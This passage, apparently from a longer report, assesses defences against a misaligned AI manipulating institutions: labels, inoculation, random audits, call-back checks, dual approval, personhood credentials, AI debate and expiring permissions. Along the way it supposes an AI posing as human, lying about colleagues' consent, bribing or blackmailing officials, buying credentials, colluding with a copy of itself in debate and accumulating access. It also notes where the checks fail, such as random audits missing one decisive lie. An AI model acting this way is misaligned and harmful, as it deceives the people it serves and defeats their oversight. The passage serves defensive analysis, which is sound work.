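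Labelling messages as AI-generated does not seem to make written arguments less persuasive. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about one of four policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. Some participants saw a label attributing the message to an expert AI model, some saw one attributing it to a human policy expert, and the rest saw no label. The messages moved support for the policies by 9.74 percentage points on average.

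Of the people who saw a label, 92% believed it. Yet the message was only 0.11 points more persuasive with the AI label than with no label. The 95% confidence interval runs from −1.73 to 1.96 points, so the label might have reduced the message's effect by up to about a sixth, but probably not much more. Labels also did not significantly change how accurate people thought the message was or whether they intended to share it.

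The study has limits. The researchers collected the data in 2024, chose policies on which few people had firm views, and corrected factual errors in the messages by hand. The label called the AI an expert, which may have offset any distrust. 31% of people who saw no label guessed that an AI had written the message, which would shrink the difference between the groups. Older participants did respond about 3 points less to the AI label than to the human one.

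Other studies have found that people are less persuaded when they think a message comes from an AI. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review from October 2026, describes research by Ji and Zhang in which an "AI-written" label made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive, although strong arguments partly offset this. It also cites a study of 554 people who discussed COVID-19 conspiracy theories with a language model. Their belief in the theories fell further if they thought they were talking to a human.

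Labels work better on images than on written arguments. *Labeling AI-generated media online* reports two experiments in which labelling an image as AI-generated reduced belief in the image's implied claim, by 0.21 standard deviations in one and 0.25 in the other. A likely reason is that a photograph persuades because it seems to record a real event, so learning that an AI made it removes most of its value as evidence. The strength of a written argument, such as one for paying student athletes, doesn't depend on who wrote it.

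Labels can also mislead. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* found that people doubted labelled headlines even when the headlines were true or a human had written them. It also cites earlier fact-checking research in which warnings on some false stories made unlabelled stories seem more believable. The Debrief's *AI-generated content* describes a study in which disclosing AI involvement made correct information seem less credible and misinformation seem more credible.

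A misaligned AI trying to pass as human would leave off the label identifying its messages as AI-written, so other people would have to detect that an AI wrote them. An AI office assistant doesn't need to hide that it is an AI. Its users may even lower their guard because they know, since Tomaino found that people argue less when they think they are talking to a machine.

### Warnings and training

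Telling people how manipulation works might help more than telling them who is speaking. In *A Policy Playbook to Inoculate the Public Against AI Text Falsehoods*, Valenzuela and Herasimenka (2026) call for measures to "inoculate" the public, which means showing people weak or explained examples of a trick so that they recognise it later. Their opening example shows that expertise is not enough protection, since Gérard Araud, a former French ambassador to Israel, shared a fake video of missiles hitting Tel Aviv.

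In the best-known trial of inoculation, published in 2022 before ChatGPT's release, Roozenbeek and colleagues showed YouTube users short video advertisements about emotional language and false dichotomies (presenting two options as if there were no others). They reported that the videos improved recognition of these tactics by about 5% on average. That is a small gain, and the trial did not test whether viewers became harder to persuade.

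Training people to recognise manipulation would also miss many of the methods an AI uses well. Appeals to fear and guilt are easy to teach people to spot, but they did not make Gemini more persuasive in Google DeepMind's study. Learning about emotional language would not help someone notice that an assistant had left out the weeks when demand for servers was low.

In Tomaino's experiments, an AI lost some of its advantage once people thought they could persuade it, which suggests a different kind of warning. An employer could ask staff to write down their own view before consulting an assistant and to argue for it afterwards. This would take a few minutes per decision, but no one has tried it over months or with an AI pursuing its own goal. Arguing could also backfire, as it did for the consultants whose language model defended its first answer more strongly each time they challenged it.

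### Advice and checks from outside the AI

An institution can protect itself even if its members remain easy to persuade. The most direct way is to keep some advisers who do not use the same AI. Buying a second model from another company is cheap but protects less than it seems to, since models tend to make the same mistakes. Human analysts who work from their own sources are more independent but much more expensive.

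An institution could save money by having people redo only some of the AI's work, chosen at random after the AI has given its advice. The table shows the chance that they would check at least one piece of false advice if the AI can't predict which pieces they will choose.

| Pieces of false advice | People redo 10% of the work | People redo 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 30% |
| 5 | 41% | 83% |
| 10 | 65% | 97% |
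| 20 | 88% | 99.9% |

Random checks are good at exposing a long campaign but poor at stopping one decisive lie, so an institution would still have to check its most important decisions every time. Even then, the checkers may not recognise false advice, especially if the AI knows more about the subject than they do.

Many lies are about what another person said or did, and people can easily check these by asking that person through a channel the AI doesn't control. In July 2024, a Ferrari executive received messages and a call from someone impersonating the company's chief executive, Benedetto Vigna, and imitating his voice. The executive asked which book Vigna had recommended to him a few days earlier, and the caller hung up. A similar trick worked on the engineering firm Arup. Humans were behind both schemes, but the same check would expose an AI that falsely told ten managers that six of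 their colleagues had already agreed to its plan.

Such checks weaken premise 5 if people make them routinely. If staff call back only when something feels wrong, a good manipulator will make sure that nothing does. Checking takes time, which puts a company at a disadvantage if its rivals don't do it, so companies are more likely to keep up the habit if a regulator or insurer requires it of their rivals too.

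Calling back does nothing about an official whom the AI has bribed or blackmailed, because that official already knows the truth. Requiring two people to approve an important action helps more. If an AI had a 10% chance of winning over each official, it would have a 1% chance of winning over both, as long as its attempts were independent. The attempts wouldn't be independent if both officials relied on the AI's summary of the case, or if one was the other's boss. Organisations can also make blackmail less effective by promising leniency to staff who report it early. This weakens premise 4, but it means sometimes forgiving real misconduct.

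### Proving that participants are people

In 2024, researchers from universities and companies, including OpenAI and Microsoft, proposed "personhood credentials" as a defence against fake crowds. A trusted body, such as a government office, would give each person one digital credential, which they could use to show a website that they are human without revealing who they are. The website could then limit each person to one account, so an AI could not pose as thousands of citizens.

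The AI could still pay people to lend it their credentials. If each person charged $5, 100,000 comments on a proposed rule would cost $500,000, whereas today they cost almost nothing. More importantly, 100,000 people would know that someone was buying credentials. If one in 10,000 of them reported it, the authorities would receive about ten reports.

The main harms are to privacy and access. People without documents could lose their say, and whoever issues the credentials gains the power to refuse them. In March 2024, Spain's data protection authority ordered World, a company that Sam Altman co-founded, to stop collecting the iris scans it uses to check that people are unique. Credentials weaken premise 4 only where an AI needs to look like many people, so they don't protect against an assistant that everyone knows is an AI.

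### AI systems that criticise each other

A person who can't judge an AI's advice might be able to judge an argument between two AIs. Khan, Hughes and colleagues tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Two copies of a language model defended different answers to a question about a story the judge had not read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. Making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate, because a true answer is easier to defend than a false one when an opponent can point out errors.

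The debaters could quote the story, and the judges could see which quotations were genuine. Few government decisions come with a text that contains the answer. In later tests by Google DeepMind researchers, debate usually worked better than advice from a single AI that might be arguing for the wrong answer. Debate had a clear advantage over letting the judge answer alone mainly when the debaters had information the judge lacked.

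Debate also needs AIs whose interests conflict, since two AIs with the same interests may both keep quiet, like the attorneys in Gentzkow and Kamenica's CIA example. Giving them opposite instructions may not be enough if they are copies of the same misaligned model. Debate uses roughly twice as much computation and takes up a judge's time, and a judge who skims the transcript loses much of the benefit. When debate works, it undermines premise 5, because hiding a fact no longer helps an AI if its rival gains by revealing it.

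### Permissions that expire

These checks look for lies, so they would miss an AI that gained power through honest deals, as in Binder's account of persuasion. An institution can instead limit what its members are allowed to trade away. A company might let managers accept an agent's help freely but have a committee that the agent does not advise review any request for more computing power, money or access.

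An organisation could also make every permission lapse after a year unless a committee renews it. An AI would then have to keep asking for what it had gained. This defence works against premise 6, even if the people who granted the permission never realise that the AI manipulated them. But renewals take time, and a useful system will occasionally stop working because someone forgot the date. Busy committees also tend to approve whatever they approved last year, so renewal offers little protection unless the members are prepared to refuse.
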